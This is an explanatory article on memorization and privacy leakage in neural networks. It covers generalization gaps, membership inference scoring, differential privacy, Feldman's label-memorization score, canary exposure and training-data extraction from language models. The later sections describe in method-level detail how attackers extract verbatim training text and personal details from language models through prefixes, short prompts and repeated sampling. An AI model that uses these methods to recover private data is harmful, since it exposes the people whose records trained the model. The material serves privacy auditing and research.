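# Whether memorization and privacy leakage are the same thing in neural networks, and how each is measured

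## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a collection of examples, and traces of those examples can remain in the finished network. Computer scientists use "memorization" for several kinds of trace, and "privacy leakage" for what an outsider can learn about the examples by using the network. Papers and audits often treat the two as the same thing. A single measurement would cover both if they were, but if they differ, a network can pass a test for one and fail badly on the other.

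Take a made-up case. A hospital studies 1,000 cancer patients who received immunotherapy, and trains a language model on their records. Each record holds a patient's routine blood results, a doctor's note and the outcome of the treatment. Given blood results, the finished model returns a probability that the treatment will work; given the opening of a note, it continues the text. Testers then find four things:

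- The model predicts the right outcome for all 1,000 patients in the study.
- One odd patient had blood results that pointed to failure, yet the treatment worked. The model gets her right, but only because her record was in the data. A copy that the hospital trains without her record predicts failure.
- When a tester types the first line of a certain patient's note, the model prints the rest word for word.
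- An outsider who holds an old blood test from a former patient can tell, from the model's unusually high confidence, that the patient was in the study.

Getting the training patients right is called fitting. Getting the unusual patient right is an example of label memorization, which means that adding a record to the training data raises the chance that the model gets that record right. Printing the note is called extraction, and working out who was in the study is called membership inference.

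Membership can reveal a diagnosis even though the outsider has read nobody's note, because everyone in this study had cancer. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) points to a real model of this kind, which predicts the effect of immunotherapy from routine blood tests, so placing a person in its training data reveals the diagnosis. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press article from the Technical University of Munich, describes a hypothetical former patient, healthy for years, who applies for private supplemental insurance and pays a high-risk premium without ever finding out why.

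Which of the four findings are the same fact? They may all be the same fact, that the records are in the model. Or they may only occur together in this hospital's model, and another hospital could find any one of them without the others. Inconsistent vocabulary makes the question harder. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found no widely adopted definition of memorization, and some definitions that contradict each other. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, describe a "zoo" of definitions for language models, and add that people treat one mathematical guarantee, differential privacy, as protection against everything those definitions cover.

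### Records, loss and the generalization gap

The training set is the list of records that the training procedure uses. A record in it is a member, and any other record is a non-member. In the simplest setting, a record has an input x, such as blood results, and a correct answer y, such as "the treatment worked".

A loss function expresses a model's error on one record as a number. The crudest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Most classifiers also attach a probability to their answer, which serves as a measure of confidence. In an example from Knolle and colleagues, a chest X-ray model might return "a 78% chance of pneumonia". The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the patient has pneumonia, a prediction of 78% gives a log loss of 0.25, and a prediction of 99% gives 0.01. If the patient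 does not have pneumonia, the 78% prediction gives 1.51. Two models can therefore have the same 0-1 loss on a record but quite different log losses. This matters for privacy because membership tests usually use the model's confidence rather than its answer alone.

Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small. What the hospital wants, however, is a small loss on patients it has not met yet. The generalization gap measures the distance between the two:

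generalization gap = average loss on new records − average loss on training records

Here "new" means drawn from the same source as the training data. Nobody can average over all possible patients, so practitioners estimate the average loss on new patients with a test set, which is a group of records held back from training. Suppose the hospital's model is right on all 1,000 members and on 880 of 1,000 new patients. Its average 0-1 loss is 0 on the members and 0.12 on the new patients, so the gap is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

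Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, use "overfitting" to mean a large gap between performance on training data and performance on new data. Others, including Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) in *SoK*, use it to mean the point in training where performance on unseen data starts to get worse after a period of improvement. A model can overfit in the first sense but not the second. If accuracy on the training set climbs from 90% to 100% while accuracy on new patients stays at 88%, the gap grows from 2 points to 12, but accuracy on new patients hasn't fallen. A team that watches only for decline would report no overfitting. From here on, overfitting means a large gap.

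The gap is an average, so it cannot single out any one patient, including the odd one. It also depends on the loss used. A model that is right on every member and every new patient has no gap in 0-1 loss, but if it is more confident about the members, it has a gap in log loss.

### Scoring a membership test

A membership test takes a record and a model and answers "member" or "non-member". Suppose the outsider's rule is to answer "member" whenever the model's confidence is above 95%, and suppose the hospital checks the rule on its 1,000 members and on 1,000 similar patients who were not in the study. With invented counts:

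| | Test answers "member" | Test answers "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 45%. Yeom and colleagues define the membership advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 15 percentage points. A test that flips a coin has an advantage of zero, and so does one that always answers "member", even though it catches every member.

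Raising the threshold changes both rates. At 99.9% confidence the rule might flag only 20 members and 1 non-member. The advantage drops to 1.9 points, but 20 of the 21 people flagged really were in the study, and the stricter test is far more damaging for those 20. No single threshold shows how well the rule works overall, so researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends publishing the full curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes its low end visible, and reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

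The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and three non-members have 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. The member at 0.99 scores higher than all three non-members, the one at 0.90 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than one. The member therefore scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. Pure chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because an attacker can reverse the answers. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models fine-tuned on sensitive records, therefore rescales the AUC to twice its distance from 0.5.

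Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different collections of X-rays, so some of the separation may reflect differences between the collections rather than the training.

An AUC can also describe a single record. In their main experiments, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each dataset, with each record in the training data of half of them. The AUC for a record is then the probability that a model trained on it is more confident about it than a model trained without it. The ordinary AUC instead compares many records under one model. Because it averages over all patients, it can be close to chance even when a few patients are easy to identify.

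### Differential privacy

The comparison between models with and without one record is also the basis of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other researchers introduced in 2006. Training usually involves chance: the starting parameters are random, and so is the order of the records. One dataset therefore leads to a whole distribution of possible models, and differential privacy is a condition on that distribution. Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set Y of possible models,

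Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y]

The set Y can stand for any property an outsider might look for, such as "all models that are more than 95% confident about this patient". The patient's record can raise or lower the chance of finding any such property by at most a factor of e^ε. The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped.

Suppose that without the patient's record, 10% of the possible models would be that confident. If ε is 0.1, the figure with the record must be between about 9% and 11%. If ε is 1, it can be anywhere from 3.7% to 27%. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000 and the guarantee rules out very little. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, so the statement that a model "has differential privacy" is nearly uninformative unless ε is given.

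Yeom and colleagues take "differ in one record" to mean that one record is swapped for another, which keeps the dataset the same size. Other authors take it to mean that a record is added or removed. A swap is one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record becomes 2ε for swapping one. Many systems also use a looser version that adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side. Desfontaines and Pejó (2019) counted about 225 variants and extensions of differential privacy in their survey, *SoK*.

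Differential privacy is a property of the process that produces a model, not of the particular model the hospital ends up with. Desfontaines and Pejó contrast it with earlier notions of anonymity, which were properties of a dataset. Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, shows why the process matters. A researcher asks people whether they have had cancer. Each person answers truthfully with probability one half, and otherwise writes "yes" or "no" at random. Someone who has had cancer writes "yes" three times in four, and someone who has not writes "yes" one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the procedure is differentially private with ε equal to the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A slip of paper with "yes" on it could also have come from a survey in which everybody told the truth, so the slip alone can't show whether the respondent was protected. The protection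 comes from the one in four chance that the slip would have read "yes" even if the true answer were "no".

A private training procedure and an ordinary one could produce the same parameters, so inspecting the trained model cannot establish the privacy guarantee. That requires a proof about the procedure, comparing what happens when the patient joins the study with what happens when the patient stays out.

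This comparison also decides what counts as a privacy harm. Dwork (2011) tells of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study has hurt Mary, but it would have hurt Mary just as much without Mary's data, so differential privacy does not count the loss. What it does limit is the part that depends on taking part. Dwork, in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls the guarantee "a promise, made by a data curator to a data subject", that allowing the use of one's data will make no difference to one's own fate. (With ε above zero, it is more exactly a promise of little difference.)

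The same distinction applies to medical models. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) want a model to infer tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had the disease in the training data. Removing the patient's record from the training data would prevent only the second inference.

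### Three premises for treating the findings as one

The common argument that memorization and leakage are the same thing comes down to three premises:

1. A model that fits its training data closely has stored that data.
2. Whatever a model has stored, someone can read out.
3. Nobody can read out of a model anything that it has not stored.

Researchers link fitting to storage partly because of how they use the word "memorization". Wei and colleagues observe that many papers use it as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". Usynin and colleagues cite several earlier works that define a model's memorization as its generalization gap, but they reject this definition.

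The clearest source for the claim that stored data can be read out is a legal essay, *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). It defines a piece of training data as memorized when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. The claim is then true by definition if "read out" means reconstructed by any technique. If it means that an ordinary user can get the text by typing prompts, the claim is stronger and needs evidence. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish these two meanings, and note that the system around a model can block output that the model itself could produce.

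They also support the converse, that any training text a model reproduces must have been stored in it. They call a model's near-exact copy of a training text "a symptom of memorization in the model". *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which audits models that predict people's movements, extends this idea from copied text to leakage in general, which it attributes to "models internalizing sensitive training data".

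If premises 2 and 3 both hold, the data a model has stored is the same as the data it can leak. Premise 1 then makes close fitting a warning sign for both. The argument also needs "read out" to cover both printing a patient's note and revealing that the patient was in the study. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) disputes what it calls the "prevailing assumption" that these two go together.

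This argument affects how people assess real systems. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) states that models which overfit "actively leak information about the patients they were trained on", moving directly from the generalization gap to a breach of privacy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues state the idea more carefully. They argue that most memorization scores and most attacks test whether the model gives a piece of text a higher probability than some reference would. When the reference is a second model trained on the other half of the data, the average excess in log probability over the first model's training data is expected to equal the generalization gap.

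All three premises are general claims, so a single model that violates one of them refutes it as stated. But a refuted premise may still hold for most models people train in practice, so the sections below test each premise against experiments as well as proofs and counterexamples.

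## Fitting the training data and memorizing a label

The first premise is that a model that fits its training data closely has stored that data. Its best-known support is an experiment in which networks could fit the data only by storing it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), and replaced every label with a random one. One cat might then be labelled "truck" and the next "frog", so no pattern connected the images to their labels.

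Training on random labels neither stalled nor slowed sharply, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues had expected. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR10 with random labels, and a larger version reached 95.2% on ImageNet. On new images, both did no better than guessing. Networks could fit random labels even when random pixels replaced the photographs. A theorem in the paper shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of labels for n records of d numbers each. For CIFAR10, with the images cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, far fewer than any of the tested networks had.

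Networks can fit training data by storing labels, and in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined whether they do so when the labels are real. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real data, it got many images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When random pixels replaced the real images, error rates varied between images no more than chance would produce. Real images evidently share patterns that a network learns early, and some images fit those patterns better than others.

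In a second experiment, Arpit and colleagues randomized only part of the labels. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, could make it harder for a network to fit random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. They concluded that networks learn patterns first and do not fit real data by brute force.

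Neither group formally defined memorization. Arpit and colleagues used the word for whatever networks do when they train on noise. Researchers can use that description to compare whole datasets, but not to determine whether a network has stored the label of one particular photograph.

### Fitting without storing

A counterexample refutes the premise as stated. Suppose the task is to tell even numbers from odd ones. Before seeing any data, a programmer writes a "training procedure" that discards its training records and returns the rule "look at the last digit". The resulting model is right on every record of every possible training set, yet it contains nothing from any of them.

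No rule of this kind is right on every photograph, but a fixed rule could still be right on all the easy ones. A correct prediction on an easy record is therefore no evidence that the model stored it. Determining whether it did requires comparing that prediction with what the model would have predicted if the record had never been in the training set.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this comparison into a definition. Let S be the training set, A the training procedure, and h the model it produces. For a record i with input x and label y,

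mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x) = y, training with record i] − Pr[h(x) = y, training without record i]

The other records in S stay the same in both terms. The probabilities cover the randomness of training. The score can in principle be negative, but rarely is in practice, and Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5. Some invented figures show how it behaves:

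| Photograph | Label in the dataset | Model gives that label, with the record | Model gives that label, without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tabby | cat | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Hairless cat | cat | 97% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Ordinary tabby | dog (an error) | 95% | 1% | 0.94 |

The model fits all three records about equally well, but it has memorized only the last two labels. The model does usually fit a record with a high score, because the score can never be larger than the first probability. For the programmer's fixed rule, the two probabilities are always equal, so every score is zero.

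The score depends on the training procedure and the rest of the dataset, so one trained model isn't enough to compute it. If the mislabelled tabby were in the dataset twice, removing one copy would leave the other in place, and both would score close to zero.

### Why the average score equals the generalization gap

Averaged over the training set, the first probability is the expected accuracy on training records. The second probability comes from a model that has never met record i. Since record i came from the same source as all the others, it is simply a new record for that model, and the average of the second probability is the expected accuracy on new records. Taking the expectation over possible training sets gives

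average label memorization = expected accuracy on training records − expected accuracy on new records

The right-hand side is the generalization gap in 0-1 loss. The match is not quite exact, because the second model trains on one record fewer, but Feldman puts the difference at less than 1/n in practice. (The lemma as printed has the two error terms the other way round, which would flip the sign. The definition gives the order above.)

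With this identity, the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues published yield rough estimates of label memorization. These are for networks without added regularization, meaning techniques such as dropout that discourage a close fit:

| Network and data | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Average label memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.8% | 0.14 |
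| Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.8% | 0.90 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | true | 99.5% | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | random | 95.2% | 0.1% | 0.95 |

The two CIFAR10 networks fit their training data equally well, but one memorizes over six times as much as the other. On ImageNet, the network that fits its training data less closely memorizes more. How closely a model fits its training data is therefore a poor guide to how many labels it has memorized, and the first premise fails for ordinary trained networks as well as for contrived rules.

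The same arithmetic weakens the conclusion of Arpit and colleagues. Feldman observes that nearly all their regularized networks still fitted the true labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on new images. The gap of at least about 20 points means these networks were memorizing many true labels. Only two of the techniques prevented a near-perfect fit, and with those two, networks that were less able to fit random labels were also less accurate on new images.

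Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how memorization is spread across examples, and neither does the gap. The hospital model from the introduction, with a gap of 0.12, might have memorized 120 of its 1,000 outcomes completely and the rest not at all, or all 1,000 a little.

### The long-tail theorem

Feldman proved that on some kinds of data, a training procedure that avoids memorizing labels will be less accurate on new records. Textbooks have traditionally treated such memorization as a defect.

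The proof uses a simplified model of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Images of birds, for example, divide by species, pose and background. A few subpopulations are common, and a great many rare ones form the "long tail". The training procedure has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is. In the most important case, it also cannot determine the right label for a subpopulation without a training example from it.

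In a sample of 50,000 records, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. One of Feldman's examples has only two frequencies. Half the data comes from 25,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half comes from 1.25 billion subpopulations, each so rare that if it appears once, it will almost certainly never appear again. In a typical sample, about 9,200 subpopulations of the more common kind appear exactly once, as do about 25,000 of the rarer kind.

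Fitting a lone record of the first kind improves accuracy on future data, because one in 50,000 future records will resemble it, while fitting one of the second kind adds almost nothing. But all 34,200 lone records look the same in the training set, since each is unlike any other record there. No procedure can tell from the data which ones are useful, so the only way to get the useful ones right is to fit them all.

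The theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

error of A ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of lone records that A gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with a probability proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by that probability gives

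τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

If a model is wrong about a lone record, it will be wrong whenever that record's subpopulation comes up again, so this frequency is also the expected loss of accuracy. In the two-frequency example, about 27% of the lone records are of the useful kind, so τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the records, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are ten equally common classes and a procedure that memorizes nothing guesses at random on these records, it gets about 7,650 of them wrong. Multiplying that number by τ₁, or 0.47/50,000, gives about 7 percentage points of extra error, on top of the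 roughly 15% that even the best procedure cannot avoid.

Ignoring the lone records noticeably lowers accuracy on new data only if many subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n. If all of them were much more common or much rarer than that, accuracy would barely change.

Feldman extends the argument to some mislabelled records. When a record is alone in its subpopulation, its label is the best available guess even if it might be wrong, as long as errors are uncommon, so the procedure should fit it. This does not apply to the tabby labelled "dog", because the many correctly labelled tabbies in the dataset show that the label is wrong, and memorizing it can only do harm. The theorem justifies some of the label memorization in real networks, but not necessarily all of it.

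Limiting memorization also increases error more for some groups than for others. In Feldman's example, capping every memorization score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records. For a group with the same number of subpopulations but only 10,000 records, it adds 3.5 points. Differential privacy with a small ε imposes a similar cap, so it should also increase error more for small groups.

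Real images almost never recur exactly, so changing a classifier's answers on only the training images would leave its accuracy on new images the same. Fitting the training data therefore helps with photographs only if the answer on a training image carries over to similar images. Feldman proves that it does for certain linear classifiers and argues by analogy that deep networks behave the same way, but the claim about deep networks needed an experimental test.

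### Measuring the score in real networks

Computing the score directly requires retraining many times without each record in turn. For 50,000 records, reasonable precision would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed only thousands because they used the same models to estimate every record's score. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so about 70% of the models were trained on any given record and 30% were not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that record estimates its score. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (50,000 images in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

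This procedure measures label memorization for training sets 70% of the full size, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high. On CIFAR-100, the models trained on these subsets reached 72.3% accuracy on new images, against about 76% for models trained on the full training set. If both sets of models fit their training data almost perfectly, the average score is about 0.28 for the subsets and 0.24 for the full set.

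On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. MNIST, where examples of the same digit vary little, had few high scores. Feldman and Zhang looked at high-scoring images and found a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and merely unusual ones, which is consistent with the theorem.

They then removed the high-scoring images and retrained. On ImageNet, removing these images, which made up 32% of the training data, lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest, and the random removal also took out about a third of the high-scoring images.

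Individual pairs of training and test images provide better evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which including a training image with a memorized label raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the test images depended this strongly on only one training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

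This is exactly the transfer that the theorem requires. The many near-duplicates in CIFAR-100 explain part of it, since the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker than that, and most of these showed similar-looking images from different sources.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. The number of images scoring above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. The other layers had already been trained on every image, so leaving one out at the last stage removed little of its effect. A model counts as trained without a record only if the record was absent from every stage of training.

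Text classifiers show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) used a faster approximation that estimates how the model's probability for the correct label would change if a record counted slightly less in training. In the 10% of negative film reviews with the highest scores, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. In all three of the paper's tasks, removing the highest-scoring records reduced accuracy more than removing records at random.

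### Recent extensions and a challenge

Feldman's theorem covers test records that resemble a training record. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorization can also help with combinations that never occurred in training. The paper proves this for a linear model, then tests it on networks that add up three handwritten digits. The researchers added characters from other alphabets to the training data, each appearing exactly once. Networks that fitted these single examples could handle new inputs containing two of the characters together. Networks did significantly worse if strong regularization had kept them from fitting the examples. Networks that processed all three images as a single input also did significantly worse, which suggests that storing the rare pieces is of limited use if a network cannot recombine them.

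In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that research in this area does not separate unusual but valid records from errors. They want models to memorize the valid records and suppress the errors. Feldman's argument implies that nobody can do this from a single record and its label, but it does not rule out methods that use outside information, such as a second opinion on the label.

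*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026) raises a more basic challenge, arguing that Feldman's score actually measures generalization. It proposes measuring memorization instead by how accurately a network can predict a random label assigned to each image. On CIFAR-100 the two measures did not correlate. Feldman's scores clustered at two separate values, while the random-label accuracies followed a single bell-shaped curve.

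The objection is partly right. When a network fits nearly everything, the first probability in Feldman's definition is close to 1, so the score is about 1 minus the accuracy without the record, and it ranks records by how hard they are to predict from the others. But difficulty alone does not produce a high score. A fixed rule that misclassifies the hairless cat will still misclassify it after the photograph is added to the training set, so the score is zero. The missing correlation is also less surprising than it seems, because one measure concerns what a network can store and the other whether its answer depended on a particular record. A network may be able to learn an arbitrary label for an easy image as readily as for a hard one, yet need the record itself only to get the hard one right.

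### Storing more than the label

A label that picks one class out of ten takes less than four bits to store, and a model could memorize an unusual patient's outcome while keeping little else from the record. The premise, however, was about storing the data, which includes the blood results and the note.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, show that accuracy can also require memorization. They construct prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate training procedure must produce a model that encodes nearly all the information in a large share of its training records, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. The result holds for any type of model.

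A simplified case shows why a learning algorithm may have to store irrelevant details. Each record is a string of 1,000 bits. Each subpopulation fixes some of the positions and fills the rest at random, and the task is to name the subpopulation of a new string. Only the fixed positions help. With many examples from a subpopulation, the algorithm can identify the positions that stay constant and discard the others. It cannot tell which positions are fixed from a single example, so it has to keep almost the whole string.

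These problems are artificial, and the theorem does not establish that the same holds for a network trained on X-rays or web pages. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), a follow-up to this work, proves for several simple classification tasks that an accurate procedure must retain information proportional to the length of a record when it has only a few examples, and that this requirement shrinks as the number of examples grows. Encoding information in the parameters also does not mean that an attacker can extract it. Brown and colleagues successfully attacked small classifiers, including neural networks, but used synthetic data.

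## Memorization as the ability to reproduce training data

A generative model outputs the same kind of text or images it was trained on, so it can repeat a whole training record, while a classifier can repeat at most the record's label. Researchers therefore began using a second definition of memorization, in which a model has memorized a training record if someone can get the model to output it.

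Testing for memorization in this second sense also takes less computation than testing for label memorization, which requires retraining the model with and without a record. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) considered such retraining impractical for large language models. They needed only the finished model and its training data to test what the model outputs.

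A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes some text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same continuation. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so the continuation can vary.

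An invented email address can show how the measures differ. Suppose the hospital gives every patient a contact address made of "patient", four random digits and "@example.org". Before training, testers add a made-up note that ends "Send the results to patient4713@example.org". The model learns the address format from other notes, so only the digits are secret, and the guessing baseline is 1 in 10,000. After training, the testers enter the note up to the address, and the model gives the correct address a probability of 1 in 1,000.

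### Ranking a planted secret

An artificial record like this one is a canary. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a score for canaries called exposure, which measures how much the model helps someone guess the secret. The tester computes the model's probability for every candidate, sorts the candidates from most to least likely, and finds the rank of the true one:

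exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If 4713 ranks tenth among the 10,000 possible numbers, its exposure is 13.3 − 3.3 = 10. Someone guessing in the order of the model's ranking would reach it on the tenth guess, compared with about 5,000 guesses on average without the model. The highest possible exposure here is 13.3, for rank one. A canary that was not in the training data would have a random rank, and half of such canaries would have an exposure below 1.

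A secret can have high exposure even if the model would not print it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of news text. The trained model ranked that number first among a billion candidates, which gave it the maximum exposure of about 30. But the model's most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong.

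*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses the 2018 formula, points out that exposure also depends on the number of candidates. Carlini, Liu and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence completion for email, with canaries containing up to three random words. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, the same as for the invented address. But three words from a vocabulary of 20,000 allow eight trillion combinations, so an exposure of 10 would still leave almost eight billion candidates ranked ahead of the true one.

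Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how well exposure predicts extraction. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data for fine-tuning, a second round of training on a smaller dataset, and then tried to extract them. In models trained without differential privacy, exposure separated the extracted values from the rest with an AUC of only about 0.69. Exposure can detect slight memorization of a secret, but it only weakly predicts which secrets can be extracted.

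### Extraction from the true prefix or from any prompt

Discoverable extraction tests a model's output directly. The tester splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, enters the prefix, and checks whether greedy decoding returns the exact suffix. This shows what the model would reveal to someone who already has the beginning of the text. Greedy decoding doesn't return the invented address, because nine other addresses are more likely. If the prompt also includes the first two digits, however, the model might well complete "patient47" with "13@example.org". Carlini, Liu and colleagues found that a model given the first three digits of a planted social security number completed the other six.

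A common version of the test prompts the model with 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. An address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so this version counts it as memorized only if the surrounding words match too. A model that printed the right address but got the next comma wrong would not be counted as having memorized it.

A real attacker may not have the note. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, therefore called a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They called an extractable string k-eidetic memorized if it appears in at most k training documents. The planted address is in only one note, so if some prompt did produce it, the model would have memorized it with k = 1, the most worrying case. Repetition within a document does not affect k, so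 one web address that they extracted from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, also has k = 1, even though it appeared 359 times in a single training document.

A definition of extractability that allows any prompt is too broad. Many models will repeat a sentence included in the prompt if instructed to, so any string would count as extractable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by using only short prompts.

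An attack on GPT-2 recovered 604 passages from its 40 gigabytes of training text, including contact details of private individuals. Tests that prompted other models with true prefixes, taken from the training data, found far more. Carlini, Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, with six billion parameters, could reproduce at least 1% of its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) considers two explanations for the gap. True prefixes may work much better than an attacker's prompts, or earlier attacks may have produced a lot of training text that nobody could verify. It concludes that the earlier attacks had been considerably more successful than reported. An attack's low count can therefore be due to limited checking as much as to the model being safe.

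### Repeated tries and near matches

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but users of real systems usually get sampled output and can try again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built this into the definition. Let q be the probability that one sampled continuation matches the true suffix. One try fails with probability 1 − q. If the tries are independent, n tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

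chance of at least one match in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. The tester can calculate q from one pass through the text, without sampling thousands of times, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the suffix. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that need not produce text from left to right, by multiplying each token's probability at the step where it appears.

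For the planted address, q is 1 in 1,000. A model trained without the note would still hit on the right digits 1 time in 10,000:

| Tries | Chance of a match, model trained with the note | Chance of a match, model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 693 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 4,603 | 99% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

An address that greedy decoding never prints will thus probably appear within 1,000 tries. An attacker who can check the results, for example by sending a message to each address, can sort through the failures with little trouble. But after 10,000 tries, even the model that never saw the note will probably have printed the address, so a match on a short secret is weak evidence of memorization without a comparison to a model that never saw the secret.

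Hayes and colleagues made such a comparison with long passages, using Pythia, a family of openly available models. They tested it on emails from the energy company Enron, which were in its training data, and on a collection of spam emails, which were not. With p set at 0.9 and 500,000 tries, the model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 4.4% of the training passages and 0.3% of the others. Differences in style between the two collections may account for part of the gap, but a 50-token passage is far harder to guess than four digits.

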